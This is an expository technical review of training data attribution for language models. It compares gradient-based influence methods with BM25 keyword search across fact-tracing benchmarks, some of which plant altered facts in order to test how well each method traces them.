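When a model answers "Sydney" and gives the correct answer, "Canberra", a probability of 0.05, one can trace "Canberra" to investigate why the model failed to learn the right answer, or trace "Sydney" to find the training examples that taught it the wrong one.

The choice matters mainly when a model has three or more possible answers. With only two labels, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the proponents of one label are the opponents of the other. For the probabilities above, the logit gradients of "Canberra" and "Sydney" are (−0.95, 0.80, 0.15) and (0.05, −0.20, 0.15), and their cosine is −0.58 instead of −1. Text that makes "Melbourne" more likely, for example, can make both of the other answers less likely.

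*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) traces the answer that the model gave, whether or not it is correct. In this paper, a positive score means that removing the training example should lower the model's confidence in that answer.

A list of proponents is not enough to explain why the model failed to learn the right answer, because proponents are the examples that helped. The model's loss on the supporting text gives further evidence. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 within the training sentence but 0.05 in reply to the question, it has learned the sentence but cannot use it to answer the question, much as Berglund and colleagues' models could not reverse the statements they had learned. If the probability is low in both places, the model has not learned the sentence. A search for "Australia", "capital" and "Canberra"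 returns the same sentence in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them, and it is not designed to find whatever taught the model to say "Sydney".

Experiments confirm that the choice of query matters. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) added two kinds of faulty example to a training set, some with wrong answers and others with explanations that did not match the question. With the model and data held fixed, the behaviour being traced determined which kind of fault the scores picked out. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports a related result for text in a conversation rather than training data. When the researchers traced a wrong value in a model's reply, their method was much better than simpler ones at finding the earlier messages that had produced it, but it recovered little of the evidence for the correct value.

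### Correcting for fitting error

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to correct influence scores for how well the model fits its data. Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but fine-tuning rarely does, and it starts from a base model that already has its own tendencies. Wu and colleagues call the resulting distortions "fitting errors".

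The method makes two corrections. It subtracts the score a training example would have in the base model, before fine-tuning, and it averages scores over checkpoints from different stages of fine-tuning. It also uses the contrast between outputs with and without a particular error. The theory behind the first correction is loose, because it replaces an unknown matrix with a single adjustable number and leaves out curvature.

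To test the method, the researchers planted errors in XSum, a collection of about 204,000 news articles with one-sentence summaries. They replaced England with China in half of the summaries that mentioned England, and made three similar swaps with other places. The altered examples made up about 2% of the data. Models fine-tuned on this data made the same mistakes. One summary described a cricket match "between China and Sri Lanka at Lord's". The task was to trace such errors to the altered examples.

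The table gives the average AUC over the four swaps. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen altered example above an unaltered one, so guessing would score 50%. CEA is an earlier method that also contrasts outputs with and without an error.

| Method | LLaMA2 7B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn (normalised) | 57.4% | 58.4% | 56.6% |
| TRAK | 58.0% | 61.4% | 63.8% |
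| CEA | 58.9% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| BM25 | 74.4% | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | 91.6% | 89.9% | 87.2% |

BM25 beat the three older gradient-based methods on average, with identical results for all three models. The corrected scores beat BM25 on every swap in every model.

Most of the improvement came from subtracting the base model's scores. For the England–China swap in LLaMA2, the full method reached 93.5%. Without averaging over checkpoints it reached 84.8%, and without the subtraction only 67.9%, which is below BM25's 78.4%. Much of the uncorrected score therefore probably reflected similarity already present in the base model, before training on any altered summaries. The test shows that the method can find planted errors, but it doesn't measure how much each example contributed, because the researchers did not retrain the models without the top-ranked examples.

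*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) sorts the errors of methods that follow the course of training into three categories. One is mismatches between the formula and the actual training procedure, such as a different update rule or learning-rate schedule. The researchers found that matching the update rule and tracing over shorter stretches of training made the scores more useful for selecting data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that the effect of one example is spread too thinly over billions of weights to measure well, so it uses gradients with respect to the model's internal activations instead of its weights.

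*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids calculating a gradient for every training example. Its method trains one copy of the model towards the output in question and another away from it, then compares their losses on each training example. But for a small step of size η, the difference between the two losses is about 2η *g_q* · *gᵢ*, which is proportional to the familiar gradient product, so a training example that the model already predicts with confidence still tends to get a low score.

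## Tests on known facts

BM25's reputation in this field began in 2022, when Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE, the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing. Fact tracing means identifying the training examples that taught a model to state a particular fact. They included BM25 only as a reference point, but on real facts, none of the methods that used the model matched BM25's mean reciprocal rank (MRR).

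### Facts the model learned during fine-tuning

FTRACE-TREX, the part of the benchmark with real facts, uses TREx, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts. Annotations on each sentence list the facts it states and mark where each fact's subject and object appear. Akyürek and colleagues created about 1.56 million training examples by hiding either the subject or the object, then fine-tuned a model to fill the gap. The queries are short template sentences about the same facts, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", where the answer is "BBC". A training example counts as correct if its sentence is annotated with the query's fact. Queries have 83 correct examples on average, counting different gaps in the same sentence separately.

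The model was mT5, a multilingual model with 580 million weights. It had already trained on Wikipedia, so the researchers tested the methods only on facts it learned during fine-tuning, meaning those where the right answer was not among the model's top three beforehand but was its first choice afterwards. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the queries from 24.3% to 47.4%, so there were many such facts.

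The researchers compared BM25 at its default settings with two model-based methods. One was TracIn, with gradients scaled to the same length and corrected for the update rule. The other, which they call Embed, calculates the cosine between one model layer's outputs for the query and for a training example. They also tried adding the TracIn and Embed scores. As a check, they included a simple baseline that gave the same score to every training example with the same answer as the query.

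The table shows averages over three random samples of 200 queries, on a scale where 100 is perfect. For the columns headed "pretrained", the researchers used copies of the model from before fine-tuning.

| Method | MRR, fine-tuned | MRR, pretrained | Recall@10, fine-tuned | Recall@10, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the query | 14.50 | 14.50 | 10.32 | 10.32 |
| TracIn | 48.56 | 62.38 | 56.02 | 57.54 |
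| Embed | 64.29 | 60.59 | 57.89 | 54.91 |
| TracIn + Embed | 58.52 | 67.66 | 61.72 | 61.59 |
| BM25 (uses no model) | 77.55 | 77.55 | 60.89 | 60.89 |

BM25's MRR was almost ten points above the best model-based result, although the researchers had extensively tuned the model-based methods but not BM25. BM25 was better at putting a correct sentence at the very top, but it did not find more of the correct sentences in its first ten results, which is what recall measures here. Akyürek and colleagues' table shows the combined method level with BM25 or slightly ahead on recall, although they write that BM25 wins on that measure too.

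The best model-based MRR, 67.66, came from the model as it was before fine-tuning, when it still got these facts wrong. This is odd if the scores are supposed to show which fine-tuning sentences taught it the facts. For facts that mT5 had learned during pretraining, the order was reversed, and TracIn's MRR was 54.45 with pretraining checkpoints and 64.18 with fine-tuning ones. In both groups, TracIn worked better with checkpoints from the stage in which the model had not learned the facts. Akyürek and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly, because facts learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many supporting examples. That difference doesn't obviously explain the reversal, which suggests that TracIn's ranking depended a lot on general similarity between texts. BM25 had the highest MRR in both groups, and its score was almost the same in each.

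### Why the model-based scores are upper bounds

Scoring a few hundred examples with gradients took about 15 minutes on GPUs for one query, and at that rate a search through all 1.56 million would have taken over a month. The researchers therefore used the model-based methods to rank only a small candidate set for each query. It contained all the correct examples, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 other random examples.

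Leaving out wrong examples can only raise a method's MRR. Suppose a method ranks about 156 wrong examples, or one in every 10,000 in the full collection, above the first correct one. The query then scores less than 0.01 on the full collection. Few of those 156 may be in the candidate set, and if none are, the query scores a perfect 1. BM25's score does not rise in this way, because the candidate set includes the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest overall.

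A method that loses to BM25 on the candidate sets would therefore also lose in a full search, so BM25's win on real facts is secure. But a method that beats BM25 on the candidate sets could still lose to it in a full search.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *FASTTRACK*, used a larger pool of 10,000 examples for 100 queries from FTRACE-TREX. BM25's top result was correct for 83% of the queries and TracIn's for 19%. Part of this gap may arise because Chen and colleagues drew their queries at random, without restricting them to newly learned facts.

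### Why the word-embedding layer worked best

Akyürek and colleagues tried both model-based methods on different layers of the network, partly because some layers may specialise in grammar and add only noise. The first layer, the word-embedding layer, worked best for both methods. This surprised them, because most earlier work had used the last layer.

The word-embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. A text uses only the rows of the tokens it contains, so its gradient is zero in all the others. In a product of two gradients, only the rows of shared tokens are left. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, write the score as a sum of this kind:

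score(*i*, *q*) = Σ *g_q*[*w*] · *gᵢ*[*w*], summed over the tokens *w* that occur in both texts,

where *g*[*w*] is the part of the gradient that belongs to the row for *w*. Like a BM25 score, this is a sum over shared words, and it is zero if the texts have none in common. The difference is in the weight of each word. BM25 takes it from word counts, whereas here it depends on how the word affected the model's prediction in each text, and it can be negative. Akyürek and colleagues point this out for TracIn, because the gradient reaches the first layer only after passing back through the whole network. For Embed, they conclude that much of its success comes from lexical similarity.

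*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) had already recommended the word-embedding layer, for a different reason. It argues that scores from later layers overestimate influence because of a "cancellation effect". Many training examples push the same weight in opposite directions, so the weight hardly changes during training, but each example has a large gradient for that weight, which inflates the example's score. Vitel and Chhabra found that cancellation was an unreliable guide to which layers work best, and that the middle attention layers gave better estimates. They judged layers by how well each one identified harmful examples in training sets with added noise, and did not test fact tracing. The word-embedding layer may therefore have done well on FTRACE-TREX because shared words are so useful there, rather than because it is the best layer for measuring influence.

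### What makes a sentence correct

The labels in FTRACE-TREX mark supporting text. *TRAK* (2023) states the assumption that links them to influence: the model should have learned each new fact from the training texts that express it.

The labels also suit BM25. The annotations mark the subject and the object within the sentence, so a correct sentence normally mentions both. BM25's query, the prompt plus the answer, names the same subject and object, so finding sentences that share these names is very close to finding the ones labelled correct.

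A passage labelled as stating a fact can match it only loosely. In one of the researchers' own examples, the query was "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" and the answer was "piano". BM25's top three results were all versions of one sentence, which says that the composer Kenneth Leighton wrote a prize-winning fantasia for piano. This sentence is labelled as stating that he plays the piano, although it says only that he wrote for it. The annotation was partly automatic, and Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain errors. TracIn's top three results were about a former pupil of Leighton Park School, a priest whose first name was Kenneth, and a church on Leighton Road. All three were wrong, but each shares a name with the query.

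Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *DATE-LM* that such benchmarks are heavily biased towards word overlap, so simple methods can score well without tracing anything. They reran FTRACE-TREX with newer models, using 285 facts and 6,708 training examples. The table gives the MRR on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | BM25 | Similarity of activations | Best gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
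| Pythia 1B | 0.680 | 0.231 | 0.350 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.797 | 0.547 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.465 |

BM25's lead was larger here than in the original study, so the lead was not specific to mT5. BM25's score varies between the rows because Jiao and colleagues tested each model only on the facts that the model answered consistently.

### Contradictions and paraphrases

Chen and colleagues examined cases where BM25 fails even to find supporting text. One query was the claim that Alloy Digital's network reaches more than 100 million unique visitors a month. BM25's first result gave a figure of over 221 million, which supports the claim. The second gave "over 95 million", which they count as a contradiction, and the third was about a franchise that had sold more than 26 million units.

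They also paraphrased the FTRACE-TREX queries with an automatic program and searched again. Precision is the share of returned examples that are correct.

| Results counted | Precision, original | Precision, paraphrased | Recall, original | Recall, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Top 10 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Top 25 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

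Some of BM25's success therefore depended on the query and the training text using the same words. Even so, its top result for a paraphrased query was correct more than three times as often as TracIn's top result for an original query.

Chen and colleagues' method, FASTTRACK, sorts the training examples into clusters by meaning, picks the clusters whose keywords match the query, and uses GPT-4 to check whether each example in them supports the claim. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72 on FTRACE-TREX, against 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. On a second dataset, built from Wikipedia revisions that contradict one another, FASTTRACK scored 0.91 and BM25 0.55. FASTTRACK scored best in this comparison, but like BM25 it does not use the mT5 model, because GPT-4 checks only the texts.

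TracIn made a different kind of mistake. For the query "Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in ___", with the answer "Maryland", its second result was a sentence about something found in Alabama, Florida, Louisiana and several other states, with "Maryland" as the missing word. That sentence does not support the claim, but training on it may have made the model slightly more likely to answer "Maryland". FTRACE-TREX counts such a result as wrong whether or not it influenced the model.

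### What the test for newly learned facts leaves open

Akyürek and colleagues partly closed the gap between supporting an answer and causing it by using only facts that mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Something in the fine-tuning must have changed those answers. But this ties the answers only to the fine-tuning as a whole, while the labels attribute them to particular sentences.

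The model could have worked out the answer from another fact. For example, Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu. The labels mostly cover sentences that state a fact directly, so a method that correctly identified the Honolulu sentence as the source could receive a lower score.

Earlier exposure is harder to rule out. mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, and a wrong answer before fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had learned nothing about the fact. The right answer might have been its fourth choice, and then a small increase in probability would be enough to make it the first. Practice at filling gaps could cause that increase, as could many sentences about similar facts. The researchers ask whether a model that gives an answer a probability of 10% should count as knowing it,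 and they note that fine-tuning may contribute little even when the answer changes.

The labels can miss most of the training examples that a model learns a fact from. When Yu and colleagues removed every labelled example for 50 newly learned facts and retrained a smaller mT5 model, its accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 percentage points.

### Invented entities and varied wording

For FTRACE-SYNTH, the second part of the benchmark, Akyürek and colleagues invented 5,000 entities, identified only by number, and linked them at random with 37 relations such as "was born in". No fact can therefore be inferred from the others, and none can have appeared in the model's earlier training data. The model's accuracy was 0% before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards.

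The researchers also reduced the word overlap by giving each entity four names and each relation two wordings. For example, the fourth entity appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". The results below are averages over two samples of 200 queries.

| Method | MRR | Precision in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the query | 36.47 | 30.43 |
| BM25 | 87.69 | 52.02 |
| Embed | 99.58 | 97.12 |
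| TracIn | 100.00 | 99.50 |
| TracIn + Embed | 100.00 | 98.07 |

TracIn ranked a correct example first for every query. BM25 often did too, probably because each fact had dozens of correct examples and some by chance used the same names as the query. But almost half of BM25's top ten results were wrong. The software split text only at spaces, so it treated "4-entity" and "entity-4" as unrelated words. Splitting at hyphens as well would have let it match them, though it still couldn't have matched "4" with "IV".

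The model-based scores are again upper bounds. For each query, TracIn ranked only a small set of candidates from the 3.19 million training examples, so its perfect score doesn't prove that it would beat BM25 in a full search. In FTRACE-SYNTH, unlike FTRACE-TREX, the facts are new to the model and the wording varies, so it's unclear how much of the reversal came from better conditions for TracIn and how much from worse ones for BM25.

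## Tests with invented or altered facts

Since FTRACE-SYNTH, researchers have built benchmarks that give them more control over the facts and the wording. They train a model on claims that appear nowhere else, so if the model repeats a claim, its source must be among the training documents they wrote or altered. They also decide how many words a question shares with those documents and can add decoys that resemble the question without answering it.

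This design removes doubt about whether the model had seen the fact before, but it identifies the source only as a group of documents. If fifty documents state an invented fact, the model may have learned it from a few of them. Even so, a method gets a perfect score only if it ranks all fifty above everything else.

### Swapped entities

For the factual task in DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues chose 20 answers, such as "Microsoft", "Rome" and "piano", from a collection of simple facts. They set aside a tenth of the facts with those answers for testing. In half of the remaining facts, they consistently replaced the answer with a wrong one, such as "Google" for "Microsoft". They added 3,000 unrelated facts, bringing the training set to 5,473 examples, and fine-tuned three models on it.

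One swap replaced "Italy" with "Canada", although the paper's list of swaps has this pair the other way round. In the altered training data, the prompt "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" had the answer "Canada", though caciocavallo is an Italian cheese. After fine-tuning, a model completed the test prompt "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada" instead of "Italy". The researchers used a test prompt as a query only if the model gave the swapped-in answer in all five attempts. The task was to trace that answer to the altered examples.

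The sentence about the cheese does not mention Ferrero, so it does not support the answer in the usual sense. It is still a plausible cause, because many such examples could teach a model to answer "Canada" when the correct answer is Italy. A BM25 search for the prompt and the answer can match the word "Canada", but that word also occurs in true facts about Canada. The other words in the query match sentences about where other people died.

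The table gives recall@50. LESS is a method that compares gradients by their cosine after adjusting them for the update rule.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |

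An average swap has about 62 altered examples, so even a perfect ranking could not fit them all into the top fifty. BM25 found far fewer of them than the cosine method did. The MRR scores were much closer, at 0.683 to 0.826 for BM25 and 0.836 to 0.970 for the cosine method. The shared answer word probably brought one altered example near the top without helping BM25 find the rest.

Not all gradient-based methods beat BM25. On the 8B model, the plain gradient product had a lower recall than BM25 and an MRR of only 0.303. Similarity of activations, which uses the model but no gradients, almost equalled the best method on the same model. On Pythia, three gradient-based methods had an MRR slightly below BM25's 0.771. The Pythia results rest on only about 25 queries, because Pythia gave the swapped-in answer to just 9.1% of the test prompts, compared with 43.6% for the 8B model.

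Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the top-ranked examples affected the models' answers. They removed each method's top ten examples per entity, retrained, and counted how often the new model still gave the swapped-in answers. Removing the cosine method's examples left rates of 12.7%, 10.2% and 1.0% for the three models, compared with 17.9%, 22.2% and 27.3% after removing BM25's. The plain gradient product did worse than BM25 on both Llama models.

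Every query had produced the swapped-in answer before any examples were removed, so these rates are down from 100%. Removing ten of about 62 examples seems unlikely to cause such a large fall, so retraining alone may have changed many of the answers. Jiao and colleagues don't report a control model retrained with nothing removed. The test is therefore useful for comparing the methods, but it can't show how much of the fall was due to the removed examples.

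### Invented functions and sorting rules

Yu and colleagues designed the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to change one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on two kinds of invented fact.

In the function task, each fact is about a function that returns the same value for every input. The researchers added new tokens to the model's vocabulary for the functions and their values, here written f2 and v2. Each document is 109 to 170 words long, is written in a style such as a tutorial or cheat sheet, and shows f2 returning v2 for a few inputs. The query is "The output of f2(67) is". No document contains the phrase "the output of" or demonstrates an input between 1 and 100, so the model has to apply the fact in an unfamiliar form.

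In the routing task, each fact is a rule for sorting one kind of object into two queues, Cedar and Birch. For example, a suitcase goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't, whatever its other properties. Each document states the rule and lists eight worked cases. The query describes a "valise" with a combination of properties, and neither the word nor the combination appears in any of the documents.

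The researchers varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, each worded differently. They also made a version of the function task with distractors. For every document about f2, this version adds a line such as "The output of g2(41) is v2", which repeats the query's wording and answer but is about another function.

The table gives recall for 50 facts, averaged over different numbers of documents per fact. As before, *k* is the number of correct documents for each query. EK-FAC is the approximate influence function that Grosse and colleagues used, and TrackStar is the method of Chang and colleagues. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the standard method and the second is for a modified version.

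| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |

BM25 did well because the query and the correct documents share rare words. With ten documents per fact and as many distractors, the name f2 occurs in 10 of 1,000 documents, which gives it a high rarity weight of about 4.6. Distractors can match the rest of the query but not this name. In the routing task, every rule has its own set of property words, so BM25 finds the luggage documents through "red strap" even though "valise" matches nothing.

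### Why the standard gradient methods collapsed

The better gradient-based methods did worse when each fact had more documents. EK-FAC's recall on the function task fell from 0.70 with one document per fact to 0.45 with fifty. TRAK's fell from 0.88 to 0.07, but much of that drop came from compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976, TRAK's recall with fifty documents was 0.51.

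The distractors reduced TRAK's recall to zero even with the longer gradients, partly because TRAK corrects each document's score for the average probability of its tokens. The model had almost memorised the real documents, so the correction multiplied their scores by less than 0.01, but it multiplied the distractors' scores by 0.17 to 0.20. This favoured the distractors by a factor of about 20 to 30.

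Distractors also had an advantage because they were short. The standard scores average over a document's tokens, and a distractor has about 12 tokens while a real document has around 250, so a few relevant tokens count for much more in a distractor. Summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised EK-FAC's recall with distractors from 0.06 to 0.44, without changing the gradients.

Yu and colleagues' modified version calculates gradients from the negative log-odds of each token and scores a document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one routing example, item names scored highest under the ordinary loss, and the document that taught the rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With negative log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

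This improvement may be smaller in ordinary models. The fine-tuning repeated each document 4 to 200 times, which produces the confident predictions that negative log-odds is meant to handle. It also damaged the models. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B answered 49.5% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. One model fine-tuned on the function task scored 31.5%, and one fine-tuned with distractors added scored 19.7%.

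The benchmark counts a distractor as a wrong result. But training on "The output of g2(41) is v2" could make "v2" more likely after similar wording, so a method that ranks a distractor highly may have detected a real effect. However, models trained without distractors were more accurate on the same queries for every number of documents per fact, so the distractors as a group did not teach the models the answers.

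### Removing examples from FTRACE-TREX

To measure how removing training examples affects a model, Yu and colleagues went back to the real facts in FTRACE-TREX. They chose 50 facts that a small mT5 model had learned during fine-tuning and used each method to rank all 1.56 million training examples for each fact. They then removed the top-ranked examples and retrained from the same starting model. Control models retrained on all the data got 86% of the 50 facts right on average, and the table shows the drop from that level in percentage points. The last column shows the share of the facts' labelled supporting examples that were removed in the largest removal.

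| Examples chosen by | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Supporting examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% |
| Plain gradient product | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% |
| The same, modified | 11 | 16 | 23 | 18% |
| TRAK | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK with negative log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% |
| EK-FAC, modified | 20 | 32 | 46 | 28% |
| The labels | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% |

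BM25 was by far the best at finding the labelled sentences, but removing them had little effect on accuracy. At the largest removal, taking out BM25's choices lowered accuracy more than taking out those of standard TRAK or the plain gradient product, but this lead is uncertain because the BM25 figure comes from only three retrained models and has a standard error of five points. Removing EK-FAC's choices had twice the effect of removing BM25's, and removing the modified version's had three times the effect, although most of the labelled sentences stayed in the training data.

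The examples that EK-FAC found also affected accuracy on facts other than the 50. Removing the examples that the modified version selected lowered accuracy by 14 points on other newly learned facts about the same relations, compared with 2 points for the examples that BM25 selected. Yu and colleagues explain that some of EK-FAC's examples teach the pattern of answers for a relation. Sentences about other people's employers, for instance, could teach the model what kind of answer fits "works for". Such examples are causes of a correct answer, but an engineer who deleted them to change one fact would make the model less accurate on others.

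Jiao and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they reran FTRACE-TREX with Llama 3.1 8B. BM25 had a recall@50 of 0.866, and LESS had 0.036. Yet the model answered 39.3% of the facts correctly after retraining without BM25's top ten examples, and only 29.3% after retraining without LESS's top ten.

### Fabricated encyclopedia articles

CATT's documents are short and formulaic. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) used more natural text, in the form of 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about invented people, places and things. Language models wrote the articles, and a filter discarded any whose title seemed to refer to something real. The researchers then further trained nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion weights, on the articles and rewritten versions of them.

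The rewritten versions were meant to be harder to match by wording. Paraphrases keep the facts but change the wording. Other versions put the same facts in an article on an unrelated subject, where a keyword search should not find them. Both kinds count as correct sources. The decoys, called anti-documents, keep an article's topic and most of its wording but delete or alter the facts needed to answer the questions.

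Each article comes with five short questions, which the researchers asked directly and in four rewritten forms. For the rewrites, they replaced many content words with unrelated ones and supplied a key to the replacements, placed the question in a role-play scenario, surrounded it with irrelevant sentences, or asked it indirectly. Each method was given the model's response, and in some cases the question, and ranked the documents. It succeeded if any correct version of the source article was in the top ten.

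The best method was a small neural network that the researchers trained on responses paired with their source articles, with anti-documents among the wrong choices. On articles kept out of its training, it had the right source in its top ten for 52.2% of queries on average. The best text-retrieval method, chosen separately for each model and type of question, averaged 35.0% in one version of the paper, where Li and colleagues compare seven such methods. The average was 37.3% in the version with the breakdown below, which compares eleven.

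| Form of the question | Best retrieval method | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Replaced words | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The eleven methods did not include BM25. The only one based on shared words was MinHash, which estimates how much two texts' short word sequences overlap. It found the source for at most 0.5% of queries in any condition. This is weak evidence about BM25, because a five-word answer overlaps very little with a whole article by this measure, and MinHash gives no extra weight to rare words. If a direct question names an invented person or place, BM25 might find the article easily. It would probably rank the anti-document highly too, but both can fit in the top ten.

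### Does the trained network measure causation?

The network learns to recognise documents that support a response. Anti-documents make it better at this, because it has to distinguish an article that contains the answer from one that is only on the same topic. Neither its training nor its testing depends on what the language model would do if it had never seen the document.

The method's results suggest that it works mainly by matching text. On direct questions, it found the source for 76.5% to 78.2% of queries for each of the nine models, despite their differences in size and developer. Li and colleagues also compared inputs to the network. For direct and indirect questions, the most useful input was an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) of the question, the response and the document, made by a separate model. With that input, the model under study affects the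 ranking only through the words of its response, as in a BM25 search.

The network can also use the studied model's own activations. These helped most when the researchers had replaced words in the question, where they gave more than three times the recall of the text embeddings. But activations record how the model represents a document while reading it, and researchers could calculate them equally well for a document that was never in its training data. They may therefore improve the matching without showing that the document caused the answer. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not definitively show a causal effect of training.

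A second method, SteerFuse, needs no training and combines a score from activations with ordinary text similarity. It averaged 42.3%, but text similarity accounted for about 96% of the benefit of combining the two. The researchers did not run a causal test, which would compare models trained with and without a particular article, and they did not test any gradient-based methods.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

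BM25 does best when the query and the correct documents share a rare name. In FTRACE-TREX, they usually share both the subject and the object of the fact, and in CATT they share a function name or an unusual set of properties. In FTRACE-SYNTH, the same entity can have different names in the query and the document. In DATE-LM, the altered examples are about different subjects from the query, so the swapped-in answer is often the only useful word they share with it.

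Rewording has a similar effect. When Chen and colleagues paraphrased the FTRACE-TREX queries, BM25's precision fell. CATT's rewording did much less harm because it left the function names and property words unchanged.

The training examples also affect how well the gradient-based methods do. DATE-LM's examples are single-sentence prompts with short answers, so little irrelevant text dilutes the gradient. The cosine method had a recall@50 of about 0.5 to 0.6 on these examples. On CATT's function task, where the documents are longer and the model had nearly memorised them, the same method averaged 0.08. Using negative log-odds on whole documents raised this to 0.99, so the gradients did contain information about the source.

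Yu and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks differ in training text, queries and tasks all at once, so the cause of the conflicting results cannot be isolated. CATT improves on this by varying the number of documents, the number of facts and the presence of distractors separately. However, it has no version in which the query uses another name for the function, and BM25's recall stayed above 0.85 in every setting they report. The effect of shared names is therefore still inferred from comparing different benchmarks, with support from the paraphrasing test.

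## Tests that change the model

Fact-tracing benchmarks mostly use models that learned the facts during fine-tuning, from a limited set of short texts. Chang and colleagues studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model acquires most of its knowledge. They trained three models, with 154 million, one billion and eight billion weights, on two passes through C4, a collection of 365 million English web passages containing 160 billion tokens. They then searched the whole collection for the sources of 5,415 facts, using BM25 and their own gradient-based method, TrackStar. They graded the results by whether the passages supported the facts and by how much the largest model changed when it trained once more on those passages.

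### How TrackStar scores a passage

TrackStar combines several corrections that earlier methods used separately. It starts with the gradient of the loss on a passage, summed over all the passage's tokens. For a query such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA", it sums over only the answer's tokens. The gradient covers all weights except those in the word-embedding layer, the layer that worked best for Akyürek and colleagues.

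The software next divides each entry of the gradient by its usual size during training. Otherwise, a few weights whose gradients are usually large could dominate the scores. The software then multiplies the gradient by random matrices, which reduces billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. Without this compression, each passage's gradient would take up about as much space as the model. Even when compressed, the gradients for the whole collection fill 87 terabytes.

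Another matrix corrects for curvature. Chang and colleagues estimate it from a mix of training passage gradients and query gradients. All queries of one type use the same template, so their gradients share a part that reflects wording such as "is located in the following country". The correction gives this shared part less weight, so a passage is less likely to rank highly just because it resembles the template. The last step scales every gradient to length one.

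In symbols, let *g* be a gradient, *V* the average squared size of each of its entries during training, *P* the random projection and *R* the curvature estimate. Then

*G* = *R*^(−1/2) *P* (*g* / √*V*), and

score(*i*, *q*) = *Gᵢ* · *G_q* / (|*Gᵢ*| × |*G_q*|).

Both gradients contain *R*^(−1/2), so their product contains *R*⁻¹, which takes the place of *H*⁻¹ in an influence function.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that change the answer

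The web passages have no labels, so a second language model labelled each retrieved passage as supporting the fact or not. The researchers checked 100 positive and 100 negative labels by hand and disagreed with 13% of the positive ones and 11% of the negative ones.

The tail-patch test used the model with eight billion weights. It tested each of a method's top ten passages separately, starting each time from the same finished model, and averaged the changes in the correct answer's probability over all the facts.

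They also ran both tests on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, labelled with the facts they state. The model did not train on this set, although C4 may contain some of the same text. The Wikipedia results therefore measure what the model could still learn from a sentence, whether or not it had seen the sentence before.

The table includes Gecko, a search method that compares texts by meaning and, like BM25, does not use the model under study. The rises are in percentage points.

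| Passages chosen by | MRR, web | Rise in probability, web | MRR, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 | 0.592 | 0.41 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54 | 0.620 | 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 | 0.365 | 0.90 |
| The labels | – | – | – | 0.52 |

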